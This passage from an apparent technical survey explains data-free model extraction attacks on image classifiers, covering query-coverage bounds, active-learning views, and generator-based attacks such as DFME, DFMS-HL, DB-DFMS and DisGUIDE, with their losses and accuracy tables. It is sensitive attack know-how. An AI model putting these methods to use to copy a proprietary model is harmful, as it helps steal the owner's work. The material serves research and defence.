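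d(λₗ + λₚLC) + √(L² log(1/γ)/2n),

where the square root allows for chance variation in the labels. The number of labelled points does not appear in the bound. As the authors point out, a new label helps only if it reduces d, so an attacker gains nothing here by sending a near-copy of an earlier query.

Variety alone does not reduce d, because d depends on how far real inputs are from the queries, not on how far the queries are from each other. Noise images can be very spread out and still be far from every photograph. A data-free attacker has no real inputs to measure from, so cannot calculate d.

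The assumptions are also hard to meet. A hard label jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, however small the step, so no finite λ exists for a victim that returns only hard labels. Even with soft labels, the rates can be very large. Sener and Savarese estimate that the rate for a convolutional network is proportional to α raised to the number of layers, where α is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron. With α = 2 and the 16 layers of the network they trained, that factor is 65,536, and d would have to be tiny for the bound to rule anything out. They also concede that assuming zero training error is not entirely realistic. The bound gives a reason to expect coverage to help, but it can't predict a clone's accuracy.

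Another weakness is that d depends on the worst-covered real input, so a single odd photograph can make it large. An average version replaces d with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the queries would have to move to become the real inputs. If the loss changes at a rate of at most λ, its average on real inputs exceeds its average on the queries by at most λ times this distance. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to analyse how the gap between generated and real images affects a data-free attack.

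### How many queries coverage takes

Suppose the real inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 in m dimensions, and a query covers every point within d of it in each coordinate. Each query then covers a smaller cube of volume (2d)ᵐ, so covering the whole cube takes at least (1/(2d))ᵐ queries.

| Dimensions m | Queries for d = 0.25 | Queries for d = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 67 million |
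| 26 | 67 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3,072 | 6 × 10⁹²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁸⁴⁹ |

The last row is the pixel space of CIFAR-10, which is far too large for queries to cover evenly, but realistic images occupy a much smaller set. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many variables are needed to describe the images in several datasets. On an m-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as rᵐ, so m can be estimated from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. The estimate for CIFAR-10 was between 13 and 26, depending on how many neighbours were used. For ImageNet it was between 26 and 43, although each image has 150,528 pixel values.

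They also tested whether this number affects learning. They used a generator with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs to make pictures of two dog breeds, then trained classifiers to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the classifier needed more training images to reach the same test error. Changing the picture size, from 16 to 256 pixels a side, made little or no difference. Real datasets with higher estimated dimensions also generally needed more training images, but SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than expected from their estimated dimensions.

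The middle rows of the table show why an attacker should spread queries over realistic images rather than over pixel space, and why even that takes many queries when d has to be small. The rows are not query budgets for CIFAR-10, because real images don't fill a cube.

An attacker without prior knowledge will rarely hit the realistic set by chance. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) puts the probability at one in ten million per random query for CIFAR-10 models. Queries outside the set can help only if the victim's behaviour there is related to its behaviour on real inputs. The paper's example is a classifier in the plane whose decision boundary is the line y = αx and whose real inputs have x between 20 and 80. Two queries on the line determine α, wherever they are. If the boundary stays the same inside the real region but follows a different line on each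 side of it, the attacker has five parameters to find and needs at least six queries. With two different lines on each side, there are nine parameters and the attacker needs at least ten queries.

They then built image classifiers with this property, which answered normally when confident about a query and otherwise gave a plausible false answer. Attackers who combined a few real training images with many outside queries lost most of the benefit of the outside queries, and some did worse than with the real images alone. Outside queries help more against ordinary victim models. On CIFAR-10, they improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of them. The authors conclude that access to real data matters more than the policy for choosing queries.

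### Copying a threshold

Covering the input space can also use more queries than necessary to find a decision boundary. Suppose a victim model takes a number from 0 to 1 and assigns it to class A if it is below a threshold w, and to class B otherwise. An attacker who wants to know w to within 0.001 needs about 1,000 queries with an evenly spaced grid, after which w must lie between the two neighbouring points that got different answers.

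Binary search needs 10 queries. The attacker queries 0.5 first, then 0.25 if the answer is B or 0.75 if it is A. Each answer halves the interval that contains w, so 10 answers shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For a precision of ε, the grid takes about 1/ε queries and binary search takes about log₂(1/ε). A precision of one millionth therefore takes about a million queries with the grid and about 20 with binary search.

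If w = 0.31, the search starts with 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125, and the last five queries all lie within 1/64 of the threshold. These queries are much less varied than the grid. The input 1 is 0.5 away from the nearest query, so the coverage argument gives no reason to trust the clone there. The clone is still nearly perfect because the attacker knew that the victim had a single threshold.

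Suppose this knowledge is wrong, and the victim also puts the inputs from 0.805 to 0.825 in class A. Binary search sends the same queries, none above 0.5, and gets the same answers. The clone puts the isolated region in class B, and continuing the search would never reveal the mistake. If real inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the clone misclassifies 2% of them.

A coarse grid followed by binary search solves the problem with 64 queries, far fewer than the fine grid needs. The first 49 queries are the multiples of 0.02 between 0 and 1, and one of them, 0.82, lies in the isolated region. Their results place w and both edges of the region within intervals of width 0.02. Five steps of binary search then narrow each of the three intervals to less than 0.001, which takes the other 15 queries.

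### Extraction as active learning

The threshold is a standard example in active learning. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) shows that the connection is general. Much of active learning assumes that the learner picks from a supply of real, unlabelled examples. In the branch called query synthesis, the learner may ask about any input, including made-up ones. Human annotators find such inputs awkward to label, but a victim model answers them like any others.

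The paper points out that every query-synthesis algorithm is also an extraction attack. If the algorithm reaches an error below ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries, an attacker can run it with the victim in place of the annotator and get the same guarantee from the same number of queries. The result assumes that the attacker knows which family of models the victim belongs to. It also leaves open how to measure error. Synthetic queries don't come from a natural distribution, so these algorithms often measure error on uniformly random inputs or as the distance between parameters, and a guarantee on either measure may mean little for photographs.

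For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the paper cites an algorithm that needs about 2m log(1/ε) queries in m dimensions, using only hard labels. This number grows in proportion to m, whereas the number needed to cover the input space grows exponentially. At Amazon's prices, extracting most of the linear classifiers tested cost about nine cents. The paper also tests an attack on kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries. The attack starts with uniformly random queries. At each later step, it generates several random points, queries the one closest to the clone's current boundary, and retrains the clone. This took between 5 and 224 times fewer queries than the earlier method of Tramèr and colleagues, which searches for the boundary along lines.

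The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still treats extraction as a problem of adaptive query design. It also reports that richer answers can reduce the number of queries needed. A single query can reveal all the parameters of a linear classifier if the victim returns the nearest input that it would assign to the other class.

### Discovering regions and refining boundaries

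The 64 queries in the threshold example were used both to discover the regions and to refine the boundaries. If the narrowest region has width r and the victim has k boundaries, discovery takes about 1/r spread-out queries, and refinement takes about k log₂(r/ε) queries packed closely around a few points. Together they take far fewer queries than a fine grid when r is much larger than ε, but almost as many when r is close to ε.

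Finding a small region takes many queries, whatever strategy the attacker uses. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, divides the line into 1/ε intervals and supposes that the victim assigns one to class A and the rest to class B. Until a query lands in the class A interval, each answer eliminates only one candidate, so the attacker needs on the order of 1/ε queries. For larger regions, Dasgupta suggests querying at random until both classes have appeared, then switching to binary search.

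*Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) notes that the exponential saving disappears in the worst case even for a straight boundary in two dimensions. A line can cut off a sliver so small that the attacker struggles to find any point inside it. A boundary through the origin avoids this problem because x and −x fall on opposite sides, so the attacker has an example of each class almost immediately. That is why 2m log(1/ε) queries can be enough for the algorithm.

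Jagielski and colleagues construct small neural networks whose output is zero except on a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the input space, where p is the number of values each input component can take. In the worst case, an attacker needs about pᵏ queries to find that part. For 8-bit pixels and k = 3, this is 256³, or nearly 17 million. The result concerns copies that match the victim on every possible input. The researchers expect agreement on real data to be much easier to achieve because such data tend to lie near a low-dimensional set.

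Even an attacker who already knew the victim model exactly could still need many queries to prove that a copy is correct. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) compares a real attacker's query count with the number this attacker would need. If the victim is certain to have a single threshold, two queries just either side of w are enough. If it might have isolated regions 0.02 wide, showing that the copy isn't missing any takes about 50 queries.

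An attacker who concentrates queries near the boundary too early may end up with a less accurate model and never notice. In an example from Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning*, the data form four groups on a line, and the two outer groups hold 90% of them. A small random sample will probably come only from those two. The learner places its first boundary, a threshold on the line, between them in one of the small groups, and then always queries the point nearest to its current boundary. It never queries the other small group, which it wrongly treats as already classified. Its error settles at 5% however many labels it gets, although the best threshold has an error of 2.5%. A learner that keeps every threshold consistent with the answers so far, and queries where those thresholds give different labels, does not miss that group.

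Attackers of neural networks usually send queries in batches, which makes the problem worse because the points that look most useful at one moment often resemble each other. Sener and Savarese tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with an idealised learner that used the true labels to favour the images on which its classifier had the highest loss. Choosing images at random worked better. They attribute this to the similarity of the images within each batch, which left large parts of the data uncovered. They support that explanation with a t-SNE plot, so it is less certain than the accuracy results.

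Attackers can pursue both aims at once, as Karmakar and Basu (2023) do in *Marich* by selecting a varied set of informative real images on which the two models disagree. Others use evolutionary search to look directly for images near the boundary.

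## Generators trained to produce every class

Class entropy can be a training target as well as a measurement. After each batch of images, an attacker can adjust the generator so that the clone's average prediction moves towards an even split among the classes. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, combined this target with a GAN in an attack called DFMS-HL. Two years later, Liu, Wen and colleagues introduced DB-DFMS, which kept the target but removed most of the other parts of DFMS-HL.

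The idea came from knowledge distillation, in which someone trains a small network to imitate a larger one whose parameters they can inspect. *DeGAN* (Addepalli, Nayak et al., 2019) did this without the larger network's training data. It trained a GAN on proxy photographs and added two terms to the generator's loss. One term raised the class entropy of each batch, and the other lowered the entropy of each single prediction so that every image clearly belonged to one class. If both terms have the same weight, minimising them is the same as maximising the mean KL divergence between the single predictions and their average. When the larger network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83.0% accuracy and the proxy photographs came from 90 classes of CIFAR-100, the small network reached 80.6%, compared with 66.2% when the GAN had neither term.

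DFMS-HL and DB-DFMS both drop the second term, so their generators can raise class entropy with ambiguous images as well as with clear images of different classes.

### One round of training

DB-DFMS has the simplest training loop:

1. **Generator step.** The attacker draws 256 lists of random numbers, turns them into images with the generator, and runs the images through the clone. The loss is the negative class entropy of the clone's predictions. The attacker adjusts the generator's parameters to lower it and leaves the clone unchanged.
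2. **Victim queries.** The attacker generates 256 new images, sends them to the victim and records the soft labels.
3. **Clone step.** The attacker adjusts the clone's parameters so that its outputs on these images move closer to the victim's, and leaves the generator unchanged.

The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 five times for every generator step. One round uses 5 × 256 = 1,280 queries, so a query budget of 20 million allows 15,625 rounds. On CIFAR-10, Liu, Wen and colleagues measured 84.1% agreement with the victim using one clone step per generator step, 92.1% using five and 89.7% using ten.

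The generator step uses the clone because the attacker needs derivatives, which show how each class probability responds to a change in each pixel. The victim returns only its outputs, and estimating derivatives from those, as DFME does, takes extra queries. The attacker can compute the clone's derivatives without querying the victim.

This loss pushes the generator most strongly towards the rarest classes, and the push disappears when the classes are balanced. Suppose the average prediction over a batch of N images is 0.5 for cat and 0.01 for ship. Moving a small amount of probability δ from cat to ship in one image raises class entropy by about (δ/N) ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.9 δ/N. If the two averages were equal, the same move would gain nothing.

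The loop is circular because the generator learns about classes from a clone that has not yet learned them. If an untrained clone returns 0.1 for every class whatever the image, class entropy is already at its maximum and the generator cannot increase it. If the clone sorts images by brightness, the generator will learn to vary the brightness, and the victim may put all the results in one class. The victim's outputs then correct the clone, so the next generator step uses better predictions. But until the victim's outputs differ between images, the clone has little from which to learn the difference between classes.

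### DFMS-HL: class balance with hard labels

DFMS-HL deals with the circularity by training both networks before the alternation begins. It also starts from proxy images. Sanyal and colleagues used photographs from 40 or 10 CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10. As an alternative without real images, they drew 50,000 pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on a plain background.

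The attacker first trains an ordinary GAN on the proxy images, then trains a preliminary clone on a mixture of GAN images and proxy images, using 50,000 queries. The attacker uses this clone to fine-tune the generator on two terms. The adversarial term rewards images that the discriminator classifies as proxy images, and the class-diversity term rewards high class entropy. A new clone then learns from the fine-tuned generator's images, using another 50,000 queries. Finally, the attacker alternates between training the generator and the new clone, one step each, for about 8 million more queries.

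The victim returns hard labels, so the clone learns by cross-entropy with the victim's top class as the correct answer. Class balance matters more here than with soft labels, because the clone gets no positive examples of a class the generator never produces.

The table gives the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column is for DFMS-SL, a version of the attack that uses soft labels and 20 million queries. AlexNet and ResNet-34 are standard image classifiers, and ResNet-34 is newer and deeper.

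| Proxy images | DFMS-HL, AlexNet victim (80.2%) | DFMS-HL, ResNet-34 victim (95.6%) | DFMS-SL, ResNet-34 victim (95.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 67.0% | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 70.6% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 92.1% | 94.0% |

An earlier hard-label method, ZSDB3KD, reached 59.5% accuracy on a similar AlexNet victim with 4 billion queries, about 500 times as many as DFMS-HL used. On CIFAR-100, where the victim's accuracy was 78.5%, DFMS-HL reached 72.8% with CIFAR-10 photographs as proxy data and 43.6% with drawn shapes.

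Sanyal and colleagues tested the class-diversity term on CIFAR-10, with drawn shapes as proxy data and an AlexNet victim. Adding the term raised the clone's accuracy by about 6 points. The initial GAN produced very few images from three of the ten classes, and the class distribution stayed uneven when they trained the generator without the term. It became nearly uniform when they included the term.

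When the weight of the class-diversity term was varied from 0 to 1,000, accuracy was stable over a wide range. In another test, with ten CIFAR-100 classes as proxy data, six weights between 100 and 1,000 gave accuracies from 69.1% to 69.7%. A likely reason is that at any of these weights the class-diversity term dominates while the classes are uneven. Once they are balanced, its derivative is close to zero and the adversarial term determines what the images look like.

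The images' appearance mattered at least as much as class balance. When Sanyal and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1% and the generator produced degenerate images. Freezing the discriminator differs slightly from removing the adversarial term, because a generator can learn to exploit a discriminator that never changes. The size of the drawn shapes had an even larger effect. With a ResNet-18 victim, the clone's accuracy was 56.3% with small shapes, 80.3% with large shapes, and 85.9% with a mixture of the two. The mixture is more varied than either set alone, but class entropy doesn't directly measure this kind of variety.

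Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the loop can compensate for an uneven initial class distribution. The victim assigned grey shapes more evenly across the ten classes than coloured ones, and the preliminary clone reached 44.6% with grey shapes and 37.3% with coloured ones. By the end of the attack, the gap had shrunk from 7.3 points to 1.2.

The long initialisation makes the attack unsuitable for small query budgets. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several attacks 5,000 hard-label queries to a CIFAR-10 victim. DFMS-HL produced a clone with 11.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Their own clone, first trained on images from a public image generator, reached 81.5%, up from 80.6% before any queries. The comparison puts DFMS-HL at a disadvantage, because its published version uses 100,000 queries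 before the alternation begins, but it shows how much of a large budget goes to learning to make useful images.

### DB-DFMS: class entropy alone

Liu, Wen and colleagues thought the earlier attacks had too many parts to tell which one made them work. Their attack, DB-DFMS, uses no proxy data, discriminator or initialisation, and its generator is trained only to maximise class entropy. Unlike DFMS-HL, it needs soft labels.

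They compared it with three other attacks on CIFAR-10, giving each 20 million queries. The victim was a ResNet-34 with 93.0% accuracy, and the clone was a smaller ResNet-18. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which they trained the victim on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy | Agreement | Training time (seconds) | Accuracy, unbalanced CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
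| Random noise | 32.8% | 31.4% | 2,749 | 40.4% |
| DFME | 86.9% | 89.3% | 3,825 | 77.6% |
| DFMS-SL | 89.6% | 92.6% | Over 10,000 | 76.6% |
| DB-DFMS | 88.5% | 92.1% | 3,596 | 78.3% |

Class entropy alone raises the clone's accuracy from 32.8% to within 5 points of the victim's. Across six different clone networks, however, DB-DFMS was always less accurate than DFMS-SL, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, and always more accurate than DFME, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. The choice of clone network mattered about as much as the choice between these attacks. DB-DFMS reached 89.1% with a ResNet-34 clone and 78.9% with VGG-16, which has six times as many parameters.

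DB-DFMS takes much less time than DFMS-SL, which makes hundreds of passes over the proxy data during initialisation, but only about 6% less than DFME. Without initialisation, DFMS-SL took about as long as DB-DFMS, but its accuracy fell to 84.9%. So without that stage, adding proxy data and a discriminator gives a worse clone than using class entropy alone.

CIFAR-10 is the only one of the three datasets on which the attacker clearly needs a trained generator. On SVHN, a clone trained with random noise reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the victim. On CelebA, where the victim sorted faces into eight groups by three attributes, a clone trained with noise reached 70.6%, compared with the victim's 76.9%.

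The unbalanced test checks whether a generator trained to produce every class equally often does badly when the victim's own classes are unequal. DB-DFMS came first, 0.7 points ahead of DFME and 1.7 ahead of DFMS-SL. But the imbalance was mild, with classes ranging from 3,200 to 5,000 training images. If the sizes rose in equal steps, the class entropy of the training labels would be 2.29, compared with 2.30 for a balanced set. All three generator-based attacks also did 9 to 13 points worse than on the balanced data, which such a small imbalance is unlikely to explain by itself. The result is weak evidence of how the method would do against a victim with much more unequal classes, such as a medical classifier in which one disease might account for 1% of the images.

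#### Three versions of the diversity loss

On all three datasets, class entropy was a better training target than the average entropy per query or the entropy of the counted top classes, though both of those also did well.

The success of maximizing average entropy per query is hard to reconcile with the claim that diversity drives the attack, because a generator could achieve the best possible loss by producing one ambiguous image repeatedly. The loss may work because class entropy can never be lower than the average entropy per query, so raising the average also raises the minimum class entropy. Ambiguous images may also be useful in themselves, because they help the clone locate the decision boundary.

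The result for the counted top classes is hard to interpret for a different reason. A tiny change to an image almost never changes its top class, so the derivative of this loss is zero nearly everywhere. Training a generator on it requires approximating the derivative, and the published formula doesn't specify how.

#### Generators without convolutional layers

The standard DB-DFMS generator has three convolutional layers, which compute each pixel from a small neighbourhood and use the same weights across the whole image. When Liu, Wen and colleagues removed the convolutional layers and left only linear ones, the clone did no better than one trained on random noise, although the diversity loss was the same.

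The paper concludes that linear layers add almost nothing to the diversity of the images. The result could also mean that the architecture contributes something the loss does not. Convolutional layers tend to make neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs, while noise images are grainy. The published experiments do not include an untrained convolutional generator as a control, which would show how much of the clone's accuracy comes from smooth images and how much from training on class entropy.

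### The effect of the clone's loss function

The attacker must also choose how to measure the difference between the victim's answer and the clone's. This choice affects what the clone learns from each query and is not directly related to diversity. DB-DFMS uses the L1 loss, which sums the absolute differences between the two networks' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The victim returns only probabilities, so the attacker takes their logarithms and subtracts the mean logarithm from each, which recovers the logits up to a shared constant.

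Liu, Wen and colleagues tried two alternatives on CIFAR-10 and left the generator's loss as it was.

| Clone's loss | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (absolute differences between logits) | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| L2 (squared differences between logits) | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| KL divergence between the probabilities | 75.8% | 78.3% |

Switching from L1 to KL divergence lowers accuracy by 12.7 points. That is about twice the gain from the class-diversity term in DFMS-HL, and eight times DB-DFMS's lead over DFME in the main comparison. The first ratio is only a rough guide because the victim models and budgets differ.

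The L1 loss was chosen because it avoids vanishing gradients. With KL divergence, the derivative for the clone's score on class k is ŷₖ − yₖ, the clone's probability minus the victim's. If the victim gives a class a probability of 0.001 and the clone gives it 0.0001, the gap is only 0.0009 and the clone barely changes. The L1 loss compares the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ by 2.3 in this example, and its derivative has the same size however small the probabilities are. The clone can therefore also learn from the classes that the victim considers unlikely.

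The effect is smaller in DFMS-SL, where Sanyal and colleagues got 91.2% with L1 and 88.4% with KL divergence, a difference of 2.8 points. Proxy images and a well-initialised clone may make the attack less sensitive to the loss. In DB-DFMS, the generator gets its training signal entirely from the clone, so a worse clone could also lead to worse queries. Some of the 12.7-point difference may therefore come from a change in the images.

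### What later work changed

The DFMS-HL results date from April 2022 and the DB-DFMS results from March 2024. Later attacks keep the class-entropy term but don't rely on it alone. They usually train two clones and reward the generator for images on which the clones disagree, as the DisGUIDE attack does.

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends DisGUIDE by enforcing class balance in three more places. It replaces the single generator with eight that share the class-entropy target, so that one can compensate if another produces too many images of one class. Before each batch of queries, it generates 1,000 candidates and selects 250, taking equal numbers from each class predicted by the clones where possible and preferring images on which the clones disagree. It also stores old queries by class and retrains the clones on equal numbers from each. With hard labels, the attack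 does not need to know how many classes the victim has, because it adds a class to the clones whenever the victim returns a new label.

On CIFAR-10, the gains over DisGUIDE were small, from 87.9% to 89.3% with hard labels and from 94.0% to 94.4% with soft labels. On CIFAR-100 they were much larger, from 58.7% to 64.5% with hard labels and from 69.5% to 76.0% with soft labels. The victim's accuracy there was 77.5%. The larger gains make sense if balance is harder to achieve with more classes, since a batch of 250 averages only 2.5 images for each of the 100 classes. Balance doesn't account for all of the gain, because two of the three additions also favour difficult images. The slow start remained a problem, and the CIFAR-10 clone reached only 26.0% after 250,000 hard-label queries to a ResNet-34 victim. The authors also list victims trained on imbalanced classes as an open question.

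Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, pointed out that a clone's accuracy can swing widely during an attack, because every update to the generator changes the images on which the clone trains. Final accuracies don't show these swings. In one DisGUIDE run on CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. A data-free attacker has no test images, so it can't tell when to stop. Their attack, MetaDFME, keeps the class-entropy and disagreement terms but trains the generator to retain features that stay useful from round to round. Between 25% and 50% of the way through the query budget, its average accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 61.2% for DisGUIDE.

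They also found that earlier experiments had given the attacker a hidden advantage. The generators produce pixel values between −1 and 1, and the DisGUIDE experiments had scaled the victim's training data to the same range, which a real attacker would rarely know. DB-DFMS also assumes this range, so its results probably benefit too. Without the scaling, DisGUIDE reached 81.8% and MetaDFME 85.2% on CIFAR-10 with 10 million hard-label queries. DFME reached 59.1% with 30 million soft-label queries.

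DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.1% in the comparison by Sanyal and colleagues, 86.9% in the one by Liu, Wen and colleagues, and 59.1% here. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared. A difference of a few points between attacks from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one generator's training target is better than another's.

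## Generators trained on disagreement and on differences within a class

A generator trained only for class balance can fill its batches with images that the clone already labels as the victim does, and the clone learns little from those queries. Two early data-free attacks instead rewarded the generator for images on which the clone and victim disagreed. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (usually called DFME), worked on the idea at the same time.

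### The disagreement game

DFME measures disagreement on an image x by the L1 loss between the two models' logits, L(x) = Σₖ |vₖ(x) − sₖ(x)|, where v belongs to the victim and s to the clone. The attacker trains the clone to lower this loss and the generator G to raise it:

min over the clone, max over G, of the average of L(G(z)) over random inputs z.

The set-up resembles a GAN in which the clone and victim together replace the discriminator. An ordinary GAN's generator learns to imitate a fixed collection of photographs, whereas the DFME generator "chases a moving target", as Truong and colleagues put it, because it stops being rewarded for an image once the clone has learned the victim's output for that image.

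These generators were developed because proxy images are unreliable. Against a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy, querying with CIFAR-100 images produced a clone with 93.5% accuracy, but SVHN images gave at most 66.6% and MNIST digits 37.2%. DFME, which uses no real images, reached 88.1% after 20 million queries.

MAZE reports clones with at least 90% of the victim's accuracy on four datasets. Truong and colleagues could not obtain the code, and when they rebuilt the method from its published description, they got only 45.6% on CIFAR-10. The choice of loss may explain part of the difference, since MAZE uses KL divergence, and switching DFME from L1 to KL divergence lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 76.7%. The loss trains the generator as well as the clone. As the clone approaches the victim, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the image shrinks, so the generator gets less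 guidance.

### Paying for the victim's gradients

To make an image harder, the attacker needs the derivatives of L(x), but can compute only the clone's part of them. MAZE and DFME estimate the victim's part from extra queries, using a method called forward differences. The attacker picks m random directions uᵢ, moves the image a tiny distance ε along each one, and checks how much the loss changes:

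estimated gradient = (d/m) Σᵢ [(L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x))/ε] uᵢ

Here d is the number of pixel values. Estimating the gradient for the image rather than for the generator's parameters keeps the problem manageable, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values while a generator can have millions of parameters. The attacker can then backpropagate the gradient from the image to those parameters without any queries.

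Each image costs m + 1 queries, one for the original and one for each direction. If the attacker trains the generator for n_G steps and the clone for n_S steps per round, the share of the budget that trains the clone directly is

n_S / (n_S + (m + 1)n_G).

Both attacks use one generator step and five clone steps per round. MAZE uses ten directions and batches of 128 images, so a round takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, and the generator step uses 11/16 of them, or 69%. DFME uses one direction, which cuts the generator's share to 2/7, or 29%, but that is still about 5.7 million of 20 million queries.

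These extra queries add almost no variety. With ten directions, 11 of every 16 queries belong to groups of eleven nearly identical images. The method also depends on soft labels, because a step of ε = 0.001 hardly ever changes the victim's top class.

A single random direction gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, typically about 89 degrees from the true one in 3,072 dimensions. But the estimate always points slightly uphill, and the small gains add up over thousands of rounds. When Truong and colleagues flipped its sign at random half the time, the clone never got past 20% accuracy. Using more directions did not save queries, since DFME needed about 10 million to reach 85% accuracy with one or three directions and 20 million with ten.

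### How the game can narrow the queries

The disagreement loss scores each image separately. If the generator produces image x with probability q(x), and L(x) is the disagreement on x, its expected reward is Σ q(x)L(x), which cannot exceed the largest value of L. The generator can reach that maximum by always producing the image with the largest L, so the loss does not penalize mode collapse.

Suppose the loss that the generator maximizes is 3.0 on one kind of texture and 2.8 on another. Making equal numbers of both gives an average loss of 2.9, and making only the first gives 3.0, so the generator makes only the first. Once the clone has learned that texture, the loss is higher on the second, and the generator switches. The queries may then cover both textures over the whole attack, although each batch contains only one.

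That can be harmful because training on the second texture changes the same parameters that fitted the first, so the clone may forget what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, attribute it to shifts in the generated images as the gap between clone and victim closes. Once the clone has forgotten the first texture, the generator can return to it, and the attacker spends queries on much the same information again.

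In practice, the generator changes only slightly each round, so it rarely settles on a single image. Direct evidence of collapse is also harder to find than the argument suggests. In the tests with 5,000 queries described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that DFME and DisGUIDE, a later disagreement attack, produced similar noisy patterns, which they attributed to collapse caused by too few queries. But at its published settings, DFME uses 7 × 256 = 1,792 queries per round, so 5,000 queries allow fewer than three updates of the generator. Its images could look alike because the generator had barely been trained. *DiMEx* (2026) treats this early stage as a separate problem, the "cold start", and uses a pre-trained image generator to overcome it.

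### Two clones instead of the victim's gradients

An attacker can avoid estimating gradients by training two clones and rewarding the generator when they disagree. The attacker has full access to both clones, so computing this reward requires no queries. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) and *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) both use this approach.

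The triangle inequality shows why it works. If the clones' predictions on an image are s₁ and s₂ and the victim's is v, then

‖s₁ − s₂‖ ≤ ‖s₁ − v‖ + ‖s₂ − v‖.

At least one clone must therefore be wrong by half the distance between them or more. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues show that their objective is a lower bound on the one an attacker would use with access to the victim's gradients, and they expect it to push the generator into more diverse regions of the input space. The inequality does not guarantee that clones that agree are correct. If both make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero and the objective does not reward the generator for exposing it. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could get stuck this way, although it did not happen in their experiments.

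DisGUIDE trains clones with different random initial parameters on the same queries. The disagreement loss uses the standard deviation of the clones' probabilities for each image and class. The generator's objective also includes class entropy, weighted 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on CIFAR-100, to stop the generator from concentrating on a few classes.

A generator can maximize even the combined objective with very little variety. Suppose it produces only five images, and for each one the two clones are certain of different classes, such as cat and dog for the first. If the five pairs cover all ten classes, disagreement and class entropy are both at their maximum, and the generator could repeat these images with a perfect score until the clones learned the target model's answers.

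With soft labels and 20 million queries, DisGUIDE's clone reached 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It passed DFME's 88.1% after an average of 3.1 million queries, 6.4 times fewer than DFME used. Avoiding gradient estimation explains only a small part of this reduction, because DFME already used 71% of its queries to train the clone, and using all of them would have reduced the total by a factor of 1.4. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels and a ResNet-18 victim, DisGUIDE reached 62.0%, compared with 43.6% for DFMS-HL using drawn shapes.

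DisGUIDE trains its clones with cross-entropy, which has the same derivative with respect to the clone as KL divergence. KL divergence lowered the accuracy of DFME and DB-DFMS by more than ten points, but it is evidently not harmful in every attack. Combining two clones explains little of DisGUIDE's accuracy, since a single clone averaged 93.95%.

### Replaying old queries

The third part of DisGUIDE is experience replay, which MAZE had also used. The attacker stores each image with the victim's output and keeps training the clone on random samples from the store, which requires no further queries. In MAZE, replay improved the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

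Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues varied the replay settings on CIFAR-10 with 8 million soft-label queries. In the first test, they changed how many recent queries the store held.

| Stored queries | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 93.06% |
| 100,000 | 93.00% |
| 250,000 | 93.30% |
| 500,000 | 93.26% |
| 1,000,000 | 93.36% |

In the second, they changed how many old batches the clones saw after each new one.

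| Old batches per new batch | Clone accuracy | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 93.0% | 9.1 |
| 3 | 93.4% | 11.2 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 13.1 |
| 5 | 93.7% | 15.2 |

With three old batches per new one, each image is replayed three times on average before it drops out, whatever the size of the store. The size determines only how far back the replay reaches, about 195 batches for 50,000 images and 3,900 for a million. Since reaching further back made almost no difference, much of the benefit in this test probably came from training more often on each answer, and less from keeping the clones from forgetting much older images. Hard labels might give a different result, because each answer carries less information.

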